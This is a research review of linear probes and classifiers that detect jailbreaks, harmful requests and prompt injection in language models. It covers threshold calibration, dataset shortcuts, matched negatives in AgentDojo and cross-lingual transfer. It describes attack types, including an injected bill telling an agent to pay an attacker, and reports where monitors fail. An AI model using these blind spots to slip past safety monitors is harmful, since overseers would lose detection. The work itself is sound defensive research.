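The best evidence on linear probes and real users' prompts comes from Tehabsim and colleagues. Thresholds set on 200 curated instructions flagged ToxicChat prompts at two to four times the intended 5% rate on all four models they tested, including Llama-2. Resetting the thresholds on other ToxicChat prompts lowered the rate to 3% to 5%. The table shows the effect on the average catch rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak.

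| Model | ToxicChat flagged, old threshold | Attacks caught, old threshold | Attacks caught, new 5% threshold | Attacks caught, new 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The high catch rates in the third column depended on false alarms that the developer hadn't planned for. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested GradSafe, using single prompts. With a threshold set on the curated instructions, it flagged 9.6% of WildChat prompts on Llama-2 and 28.6% on Mistral. Both rates exceed the 5% target but are far below 91%, so Sheta and colleagues' result is probably unusually bad.

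Recalibration doesn't always lose so many detections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. At the default threshold, standard probes flagged 41–80% of conversations without such instructions. With a threshold set on normal traffic, they still caught a median of 91% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

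Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that a probe's ranking can survive a change of model. The study trained harm probes on four base models, which had not yet learned to act as chatbots, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a "distilled" model fine-tuned on examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but AUROC on XSTest, the benchmark used to train the probes, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

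Thresholds did not carry over as well to new data. XSTest has 450 prompts, and the safe and unsafe ones share alarming words (one safe prompt is a question about how to kill a Python process). Tsatsos then tested the base models' probes on OR-Bench and ordinary instructions. At the default threshold, p = 0.5, the probes flagged 0–3% of the ordinary instructions and 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't.

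Neither range tells an operator the false-positive rate on a particular service, because that depends on how often its users send alarming but harmless prompts. Suppose 5% of harmless prompts are of this kind and the probe flags 35% of them, along with 1% of the others. The overall false-positive rate is then

0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.7%

Nearly two thirds of the false alarms come from 5% of the prompts. A synthetic set of only everyday requests would miss them.

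Another threshold, chosen to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, caught only 19–34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench. Some of this drop may come from overfitting, because the probes had apparently been trained on the same XSTest prompts used to set the threshold, and a probe usually gives its training examples more extreme scores. The threshold was only part of the problem, since the probes also separated harmful from benign prompts less well on OR-Bench, with AUROC between 0.67 and 0.84.

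The default threshold also became less reliable on the distilled models. On those models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of the alarming but harmless prompts, although their AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042.

Similar failures occur in models that process both images and text. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports false-positive rates of up to 79% for thresholds meant to give 5%. Resetting the thresholds on harmless examples from the new dataset met the study's target in every case, but the researchers tested the new thresholds on the same examples they had used to set them.

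### WildChat as a calibration set

Developers without traffic of their own often use WildChat, a set of about a million conversations. Zhao and colleagues collected them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of opening requests were for creative or assisted writing and 7% were about coding, so WildChat could be a poor guide to false alarms on a programming service.

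WildChat also contains some harmful content. At least one of two automated filters flagged 10.5% of its user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. A developer who treats the whole dataset as harmless will tend to set the threshold too high. Removing everything that a filter flags risks setting it too low, because this also removes harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

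Even two collections of real conversations can require different thresholds. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set thresholds for seven monitors, including two activation probes, so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 filtered WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flagged 2.0–3.6% of LMSYS-Chat prompts filtered the same way. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the LMSYS-Chat prompts flagged only 0.2–0.5% of the WildChat prompts.

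This difference greatly affected the catch rate. Karne tested the monitors on 344 harmful requests that Gemma-4-31B refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more gently. The linear probe stopped 74 of them with the WildChat threshold and 18 with the LMSYS-Chat threshold. WildChat matched Anthropic's live traffic more closely, but the company could only know this after running its classifiers on that traffic.

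### Setting the threshold on real traffic

These results support a simple procedure for an operator with access to traffic. The operator first decides how many false alarms its reviewers can check. Suppose the service handles a million conversations a day and reviewers can check 2,000 flags in that time. If harm is rare, most flags will be false, so the false-positive rate α should be about 0.2%.

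The operator then draws a random sample of recent conversations and scores it with the same model, probe and pooling rule that the service uses. After removing the harmful conversations, the operator sets

threshold = Q₁₋α(scores of the harmless sample)

where Q₁₋α is the score that a share 1 − α of the sample doesn't exceed. With 50,000 conversations and α = 0.2%, about 100 score above the threshold.

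Removing harmful conversations matters most when α is close to the base rate. If 0.1% of the 50,000 conversations are harmful, those 50 could make up half of the top 100 scores. The actual false-positive rate would then be only 0.1%, and the probe would miss more attacks than necessary. Reviewers can start with the few hundred highest-scoring conversations rather than label all 50,000, because harmful conversations that score well below the threshold barely affect it.

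The sample also has to be large enough for the chosen rate. For m harmless conversations, the standard error of the false-positive rate is roughly

√(α(1 − α)/m)

With α = 0.2% and m = 50,000, this is 0.02 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 0.16% and 0.24%. With only 200 conversations, even a 5% target could turn out to be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a more cautious guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, the true rate is at most

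α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

For the sample of 50,000 and δ = 5%, the upper limit is about 0.8%. Both calculations assume that future harmless traffic resembles the sample. The operator can check this with a second sample from a later week, and should reset the threshold whenever the model, the pooling rule or the service changes. Sheta and colleagues also recommend accounting for length, for example with a separate threshold for long conversations.

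None of these steps limits the number of missed attacks, which the operator has to measure separately for each known kind of attack. With a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on ToxicChat, Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe on Llama-3 caught 68% of attacks on average but none of those from SAA, a method that adds an optimised string of text to the request. If the probe catches too few attacks at the highest false-positive rate the service can tolerate, the operator needs a better probe or a second classifier.

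## Pooled public datasets, and matched negatives as a repair

A developer can also train a probe on a pool of public datasets. Researchers have released many collections of attacks and harmless prompts, which together are more varied than anything most developers could write or label themselves. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin trained linear probes on 18 such datasets, which total about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads). The harmless texts are mostly ordinary instructions and office emails.

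### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers usually test such a probe by shuffling the examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. Every test example then comes from a dataset the probe was also trained on. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the developer trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset. Fomin merged two similar datasets, so this meant training 17 probes for each language model.

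On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on unseen datasets. The probes therefore misordered about 9% of malicious–harmless pairs instead of 0.4%. On three other models, AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165. These figures may exaggerate the problem a little, because Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.7 need not mean the same thing for each. But accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell on all six datasets that come with their own test examples:

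| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset seen in training | Accuracy, dataset unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
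| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small differences in the last two rows mean little. The Enron result would worry an operator most. A probe trained without Enron emails flagged 17.4% of them, compared with 0.8% for one trained with them.

The catch rate on plain harmful requests depended heavily on the dataset. The probes caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, which also contains requests that come with a longer context. When Fomin tested on one of these datasets, the other was in the training data. When he left out both, the overall catch rate on them fell from 71% to 45%, so training on one clearly helps the probes catch requests in the other.

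These catch rates use a threshold of 0.5 and depend on which token the activation comes from. Using a different token raises the catch rate to 65% on HarmBench but lowers it from 71% to 29% on LLMail-Inject, a set of emails with hidden instructions. A developer who hadn't seen the target data couldn't know which token to choose.

An ordinary text classifier did much better than the probes on harmful requests. LlamaGuard, which Meta fine-tuned for this purpose, caught 97% of the two collections and flagged 3.0% of harmless texts. The probes caught 65% at a stricter threshold, which flagged 3.7% of harmless texts. LlamaGuard did worse than the probes on injections hidden in emails and documents, catching 27% compared with their 53%.

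### Recognising the source instead of the attack

Fomin suspected that the probes were partly learning to recognise datasets. To check whether the activations contain enough information for this, he trained a second linear classifier to predict which dataset each text came from. It was right 89.1% of the time with raw activations and 96.6% with sparse-autoencoder features. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

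In this pool, a probe can usually infer the label from the source dataset. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so a probe can classify every Enron email correctly by learning what office email looks like. The mixed datasets have this problem too, as Jayavibhav's 25-point drop shows.

The dataset classifier's accuracy doesn't prove that the probes rely on the source, since the datasets also differ in the kinds of attack they contain. Fomin therefore removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source and trained the probes again. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions hardly changed it. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to detect attacks. The effect varied widely between datasets, from a rise of 21 points on LLMail-Inject to a fall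 of 34 on InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents that use software tools.

### Why reweighting did not help

Removing the source directions was one of seven standard fixes that *When Benchmarks Lie* reports:

| Fix | Change in accuracy on unseen datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Remove the directions that identify the source | −1.75 |
| Give every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Give small datasets moderately more weight | −0.5 |
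| Give every kind of attack the same total weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless examples | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Train features that hide the source | +0.4 |
| Drop sparse features that depend on one dataset (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

Average accuracy on unseen datasets was 81.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so none of these changes comes close to solving the problem. Class balancing could not help much because the original probes already gave harmful and harmless examples equal total weight.

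There is also a simple reason why weights can't remove this kind of shortcut. Suppose a dataset has M malicious and H harmless examples, with weights w_M and w_H. A classifier that recognises the dataset will learn to predict harm with probability

w_M M / (w_M M + w_H H)

If the dataset has no harmless examples, H = 0 and the probability is 1 regardless of the weights. Reweighting only changes how much Mosscap counts in training, so it can't create harmless messages that look like Mosscap's password attacks.

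Training features to hide which dataset an example came from sounds more promising, since a similar method helped OpenAI's moderation filter. But OpenAI had unlabelled text from the service it wanted to monitor, while Fomin trained his probes without any examples from the held-out dataset. He found no settings that gave both higher accuracy and stable results.

### Harmless requests with a harmful sentence structure

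Fomin's experiments show that probes fail on new datasets but provide less evidence about which cues the probes learn. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset, such as the ordinary instructions in Alpaca, and one harmful dataset. On new examples from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98%. On unseen data, probes for seven models caught 0% to 30.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of AdvBench.

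In these tests, both harmful training sets consisted of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions. A probe could therefore have learned that questions are harmful and instructions are not, which would explain why it missed AdvBench requests such as "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally". On Llama-3.1-8B, the two-dataset probes caught at most 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench, compared with 90.8% and 42.8% when training on Fomin's much larger pool.

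Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench to change their structure, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. The probes had evidently learned to detect the phrasing of the requests.

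Individual words also affected the probes' results. The probes flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts that sound alarming, and a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original datasets as the probes did.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. Their experiments don't support such a broad claim, because the style of a request was enough to predict its label in every training set. They tried other classifiers, layers and models, but never trained on the harmless rewrites, which are matched negatives and so an obvious addition to the training data.

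### Building matched negatives for prompt injection

Kale and Vishwanath did train on matched negatives, for probes that detect prompt injection. They used AgentDojo, a simulation in which an AI agent carries out tasks in a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel service. An attacker has hidden instructions in some of the files and messages the agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models and scored the activations just before each action.

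In the usual training and test data, the positive examples come from the moment when the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives come from other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore also differ in how far the run has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. A classifier that used only seven numbers describing position and length, with no text or activations, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. Probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the test can hardly distinguish a good probe from a classifier that uses only position and length.

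To remove these cues, Kale and Vishwanath added new versions of attacks that use one particular format, a block addressed to the agent and signed with the user's name. In one task, the agent opens a bill that it has to pay, and the file contains such a block asking it to send money to the attacker. The attack and its three variants all occur at the same point in the task:

| Version of the bill | Attack formatting | Attacker's request | Label |
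|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | Yes | Yes | Attack |
| Plain-text attack | No | Yes | Attack |
| Look-alike, with a notice that a meeting has moved | Yes | No | Harmless |
| Clean twin, with only the bill | No | No | Harmless |

The clean twin of an attacked prompt comes from a run of the same task without the attack. In a check on four models, 85–89% of twins were identical to the attacked prompt except for the injection. The look-alike keeps the formatted block but replaces the request with a harmless notice.

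Some simplified algebra shows why this works. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part p for the position in the run, f for the formatting, r for the attacker's request and n for the harmless notice. A probe like Sadhu and colleagues' uses the difference between the two class averages as its direction. In the usual data, attacks have the form p₁ + f + r and other moments are simply p₂, so the difference is

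(p₁ − p₂) + f + r

With equal numbers of the four versions in the table, it is

(p + f/2 + r) − (p + f/2 + n/2) = r − n/2

Position and formatting cancel out because they occur equally often in both classes. In Kale and Vishwanath's data they cancel only partly, because the training set also includes ordinary moments and attacks in five other formats.

### What the negatives removed

Matched negatives removed most of the false alarms in applications seen during training. At the default threshold, changing only the training data lowered the share of clean twins flagged from 41–80%, depending on the model, to 4–27%, and the share of look-alikes flagged from 92–98% to 3–16%.

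They also added the ingredients separately. These are medians over the six models:

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean examples from other moments | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

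The second row adds as many clean examples as the third, but they come from other moments in the runs and help much less. Adding harmless data is therefore not enough unless it matches the attacks. Twins hardly reduce false alarms on look-alikes, because they don't contain the attack formatting.

The last column shows results on ordinary instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, which none of the probes had trained on. The full training set, which also includes plain-text attacks and more clean examples, gave a rate of 33%. This is a large improvement, but an agent that reads office email will meet many such instructions.

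The look-alikes also helped less with other formats. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices after attack markers such as "TODO:", the full training set lowered the false-positive rate from 92% to 49%. The rate was 11% in the format used for the training look-alikes. The other markers appeared only in attacks in the training data, so the probe could still use them to predict an attack.

Training on matched data also helped a classifier that counts words in the latest text the agent has read. In familiar applications, it flagged 4% of look-alikes, down from 81%. Better training data can evidently remove a shortcut whether a classifier uses activations or words.

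The benefit of matched negatives depends on the threshold. If 1% of the texts an agent reads contain attacks, the probe trained with matched negatives would send about 74,000 texts per million to a second, slower check at the default threshold, compared with 211,000 for the same probe trained on the usual data. At a threshold that flagged 1% of normal texts in the training applications, both probes sent far fewer texts to the second check and caught most of the attacks that had fooled the agent (95% with matched negatives and 91% without).

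### Applications missing from the training data

Kale and Vishwanath also trained probes on two of the four applications and tested them on the other two. The table compares medians for the same type of classifier with and without matched negatives. "Successful attacks" are those that fooled the agent.

| | Seen, usual data | Seen, matched negatives | New, usual data | New, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
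| AUROC, attacks against clean twins | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Plain-text attacks caught | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |
| Successful attacks caught, threshold from training applications | 91% | 95% | 69% | 82% |
| Successful attacks caught, threshold from test application | 86% | 94% | 82% | 74% |

False alarms stay low in new applications, but AUROC against clean twins rises only from 0.91 to 0.92, so the probe ranks attacks above twins hardly better than before. Most of the drop in flagged twins must therefore come from lower scores overall, and an operator could get much the same effect by raising the threshold. The lower scores also explain why the probe catches only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold. In familiar applications, the probe does get better at separating attacks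 from twins, with AUROC rising from 0.92 to 0.98.

Results in new applications also varied by model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, matched negatives raised the catch rate from 49% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B but lowered it from 62% to 54% on Nemotron-Nano-9B. Adding a third training application changed AUROC by at most 0.04.

A remaining shortcut may explain part of the better performance in familiar applications. AgentDojo reuses one attacker account within each application, such as a single bank account number for all fraudulent transfers. A probe could learn to recognise that number, which appears in neither the twins nor the look-alikes, but this would not help it in a new application.

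### What matched examples cannot supply

Synthetic training data can fail in the same way when the texts in use have a different form. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker, an existing detector that reads a model's attention weights instead of its activations. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's processing of the current one. Each of the model's many attention heads has its own set. For each head, the detector calculates

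focus = attention to the user's instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

If an attention head puts 0.3 of its attention on the instruction and 0.1 on an email, its focus is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. An injection in the email is supposed to draw attention away from the instruction and lower the focus. Attention Tracker used short synthetic examples to choose the heads that show this drop most clearly, and claimed that the same heads would work on any dataset.

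With heads chosen in this way, Attention Tracker had an average AUROC of 0.97 on Deepset, which consists of short, simple prompts, but only 0.57 on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo figure is very imprecise because Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 examples. The detector scored 0.72 and 0.89 on two larger sets of attacks on agents, so it doesn't always fail on such attacks.

The detector needed both training examples from the right setting and a classifier that could use them. Training on AgentDojo itself raised the score only to 0.62. A new version that gives each attention head its own weight reached 0.94 with the same training data, but only 0.62 with the synthetic data. On one model, 42% of heads paid more attention to the user's instruction when an AgentDojo attack was present, whereas Attention Tracker relies on heads paying less.

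Kawasaki and Lee also trained an activation probe on matched pairs. They took 272 attack emails from LLMail-Inject and had GPT-4o-mini delete the injected instructions without changing the rest. The probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on new pairs from this set but only 0.54 to 0.59 on the three other datasets. A probe trained on Deepset, which has no such pairs, did better on two of the three datasets it hadn't seen, with 0.77 on InjecAgent and 0.70 on LLMail-Inject.

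The pairs may have been less closely matched than they sound. Some emails consisted almost entirely of the attack, and GPT-4o-mini was told to return only what was left, even if that was a word or two. A probe could therefore learn that very short emails are harmless. Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes guard against this by adding harmless text of a similar length.

Matched negatives can remove a cue that the developer has noticed and can put in both classes, but even perfect pairs would not have supplied kinds of attack missing from the training data. This is the coverage problem that Checkervarty measured. In the algebra above, the direction that remains after position and formatting cancel is r − n/2, and r comes entirely from the attackers' requests in the training data. If those requests are all about bank transfers, the probe learns little about requests to forward private emails.

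Matched negatives are also harder to make for harm probes than for injection probes. An injection is a separate passage, so deleting it usually leaves a natural text. In a jailbreak told as a story, the harm may run through the whole text, and removing it means rewriting most of the example, which can introduce new cues. Security experts can instead select hard negatives from genuine requests, as they did for Google, but these are not matched to particular attacks. When the harm depends on who is asking, as with a request for a former colleague's address, no rewording will produce a reliably harmless version.

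A developer could build matched negatives by editing the harm out of confirmed attacks in its own traffic, where that is possible. The pairs would keep the typos, small talk and formatting of real users. Fomin used mostly unmatched public data and Kale and Vishwanath used simulated applications, so neither study shows how well this would work for a harm probe. To find out, a developer would need to train one probe with the matched negatives and one without, then test both on data from a source not used to train either.

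## Languages other than English

The choice of negatives also affects whether a probe trained in English appears to work in other languages. Most labelled harm data is in English, so developers want such probes to transfer. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) used ten languages with plenty of online text to find a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, then applied it to 13 others. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, and far above chance even in low-resource languages, which have little text for training models. Requests in those languages scored lower overall, so the old threshold often failed, but one or two labelled examples per class were often enough to set a better one.

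However, the harmless examples were translations of ordinary Alpaca instructions. A probe can often tell these from harmful requests by subject alone.

### An English probe with easy and hard negatives

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the test with harder examples. They fitted logistic-regression probes to activations from English prompts and applied them unchanged to machine translations into nine languages. The easy version of the test contrasts 200 harmful requests from AdvBench with 250 Alpaca instructions. The hard version uses XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones made by editing the safe prompts as little as possible, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person" (*XSTest*, 2023).

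Each version had its own probe, trained on that version's English prompts. The table shows AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, averaged over the languages in each group.

| Languages | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French, Spanish, Mandarin (high-resource) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi (mid-resource) | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
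| Swahili, Telugu, Amharic (low-resource) | 0.989 | 0.713 | 0.957 | 0.706 |

Balani and Panda give numerical 95% confidence intervals only for the low-resource languages on Qwen with hard negatives. AUROC was 0.561 for Amharic (0.496 to 0.601), 0.791 for Telugu (0.666 to 0.899) and 0.786 for Swahili (0.725 to 0.843).

None of these intervals overlaps those of the high-resource languages, and the one for Amharic includes chance performance. However, the intervals account only for the choice of prompts, and with three languages per group, choosing different languages could change the averages considerably.

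### Why easy negatives hid the loss

AdvBench and Alpaca differ in much more than harm. A classifier that used only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy version and 0.534 on the hard one. Subject matter is probably a stronger cue than length. If a model still represents the topic of a Swahili text, such as hacking or weapons, a probe can separate the easy examples without detecting what the user wants to do.

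AUROC also changes very little when two groups are already far apart. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With easy negatives, the English AUROC rounds to 1.000, so d is at least 4.7. For Swahili on Qwen, an AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a d of about 3.3. The distance has shrunk by at least 1.3 standard deviations, yet AUROC has fallen by only 0.009. If d had fallen by the same amount from 2.4 to 1.1, AUROC would have dropped from 0.955 to 0.78. So even the easy test contained signs of a loss, but they were hard to see.

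The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives, because the harmful prompts and the layer also change. Balani and Panda chose the layer based on its results in English. On Qwen, they used layer 13 for the easy version and layer 23 for the hard one. Later layers might transfer less well between languages regardless of which negatives are used. A cleaner test would change only the negatives.

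### Could the translations be at fault?

To check the translations, Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English and scored how closely the character sequences matched the originals, from 0 to 100. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but AUROC on Qwen fell by 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. Translation quality, as measured here, can't explain why the drops differ.

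A back-translation can look good even when the translation is bad. Several of XSTest's safe prompts depend on English words with two meanings. Another language may use different verbs for ending a computer process and killing a person, so a word-for-word translation of "kill a Python process" could confuse a native speaker and still translate back into perfect English. Such errors matter more on the hard version, where one or two words often decide the label.

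Another possible cause is the way models split text into tokens. Qwen needs about 8.2 tokens in Telugu for each English word, compared with 1.1 in Mandarin. AUROC tended to fall more in languages that needed more tokens. However, Hindi needs slightly more tokens than Amharic on Qwen, and its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. Once Balani and Panda accounted for both translation quality and token counts, the effect of the resource group was no longer statistically significant, but nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

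### Readable in a language, but not by an English probe

Applying an English probe unchanged to another language tests only whether harm lies along the same direction in both languages. Balani and Panda's experiment does this, so it can't establish their conclusion that the model's representation of harm degrades in low-resource languages. Testing whether harm is readable in Swahili at all requires training a probe on Swahili examples and testing it on other Swahili examples.

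Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested harm probes in 18 languages. They took 385 harmful AdvBench prompts, had GPT-5.4 replace the harmful phrases with harmless ones, and translated both versions. Human reviewers checked that the English pairs kept the same structure and length. For each language, the researchers trained a probe on part of the data and tested it on the rest. On Qwen, Aya and Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was at least 0.85 in every language group except the one with the least training text, where probes for Yoruba and Zulu came close to chance in the later layers.

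Both studies tested probes on Swahili. Ifebi and colleagues' Swahili probes scored at least 0.85, while Balani and Panda's English probes scored 0.786 on Qwen and 0.767 on Aya with hard negatives. The English probes may have scored lower because the models represent harm in Swahili partly along directions that an English probe doesn't use. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different prompts. Training a Swahili probe on Balani and Panda's translated XSTest prompts would test it.

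Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the directions their probes used in English and in other languages. The angle was 40–65° for high-resource languages and 85–90° for those with the least text, where 90° means the directions have nothing in common. The smaller angles don't prevent transfer, since Balani and Panda's English probes worked almost perfectly in French and Spanish. Some of the angle may be noise, because probes fitted to a few hundred examples, each with thousands of numbers, vary a good deal between samples.

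The Yoruba results conflict in a different way. A direction that Aziz and colleagues derived from other languages separated harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts well above chance, whereas the probes that Ifebi and colleagues trained in Yoruba nearly failed in the later layers. The more likely explanations are that Aziz and colleagues used easier negatives and read from earlier layers. The difference in training language can't explain the conflict, because a probe trained in Yoruba should normally do at least as well on Yoruba prompts as one trained in other languages.

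### The English direction in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested transfer to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and then rewrote them to suit local usage. For each language, the researchers calculated the difference r between the average activations of harmful and safe prompts, and measured how much of the English difference remained:

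retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

Across three models and four languages, the retained share for the corrected translations was below 10% in 11 of 12 cases, including six where it was negative. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 27%.

A low retained share doesn't imply a low AUROC, so this result is not necessarily worse than those of Balani and Panda, although it looks much worse. If the distance between the averages falls to a tenth and the spread of scores falls by the same factor, the ranking is unchanged. Oppong and colleagues also applied an English logistic probe, but they report its average confidence on harmful prompts instead of an AUROC. That average can be low because all scores in a language are lower, which a new threshold would fix.

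A further problem is that Oppong and colleagues took the safe prompts from different datasets in different languages, including a collection of parallel English and Twi text. The measured difference in Twi therefore reflects the change of dataset as well as harm. This could lower the retained share even if the model represented harm identically in Twi and English.

### Translated and real conversations in PolyGuard

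The three studies of language transfer mostly test probes on translations or edited translations. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, compared translated data with real conversations, though they trained text classifiers rather than probes. Their training set has 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million are machine translations from WildGuardMix, which contains both generated and real English text. The other 0.43 million are real conversations from LMSYS-Chat and WildChat.

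The two parts were also labelled differently. For WildGuardMix, Kumar and colleagues combined the judgements of several models with the dataset's existing labels, then copied the results to every translation. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations. The most common harms are non-violent crime and hate in WildGuardMix, and sex crimes and sexual content in the real conversations.

The next table shows F1 on translated WildGuardMix test data, average F1 on several outside safety datasets, and the average share of unsafe text caught in another outside collection.

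| Model and training data | Translated test, F1 | Outside datasets, F1 | Unsafe text caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, translated | 85.0% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, real | 64.7% | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 83.8% | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| Ministral-8B, translated | 84.3% | 73.9% | 77.1% |
| Ministral-8B, real | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.8% |
| Ministral-8B, both | 83.4% | 73.9% | 77.3% |
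| Qwen2.5-0.5B, translated | 82.2% | 70.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, real | 59.4% | 65.1% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, both | 80.1% | 70.4% | 78.8% |

For the two larger models, classifiers trained on the real conversations did at least as well on outside data as those trained on the translations, with less than a third as many examples. The translations' large lead on the first test is weak evidence about real use, because that test comes from the same dataset as the translations. The last column ignores false alarms, so a classifier that flags more of everything would score higher there. Kumar and colleagues trained each version only once, and they didn't match the two sources for size, labels or kinds of harm.

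When Kumar and colleagues added real conversations to the translations, performance improved most on ToxicChat, the only benchmark in the comparison drawn from the same kind of chatbot traffic. An operator monitoring a chatbot should probably give that result more weight than the averages.

### What translation leaves out

Many people mix languages in chats, and translating a complete prompt removes that mixture. Kumar and colleagues' larger Qwen classifier had an F1 of about 88% on prompts that mix languages, compared with 94% on the English versions. Translation also tends to turn slang, abbreviations and informal spelling into standard written language, so a probe's translated training data may contain no examples of how people actually type.

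Translated prompts lack local references because the English originals don't contain them. The Indonesian dataset IndoSafety adds questions about regional separatism, local customs and supernatural claims, which native speakers wrote or edited. Aziz and colleagues' calibrated classifiers missed only 2–3% of these region-specific harmful prompts. In Oppong and colleagues' study, local rewriting changed the activations much less than switching from English did, but many of the rewrites were small. In one Swahili prompt about a fake bank account, "bandia" became "feki", another word for "fake".

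These results suggest that probes can recognise some local forms of harm, but not that probes can distinguish these from harmless local text. For the IndoSafety test, Aziz and colleagues again used translated Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples. A Swahili-speaking farmer might ask how to sharpen a *panga*, a machete used for everyday work. A translated English dataset probably wouldn't include this natural hard negative.

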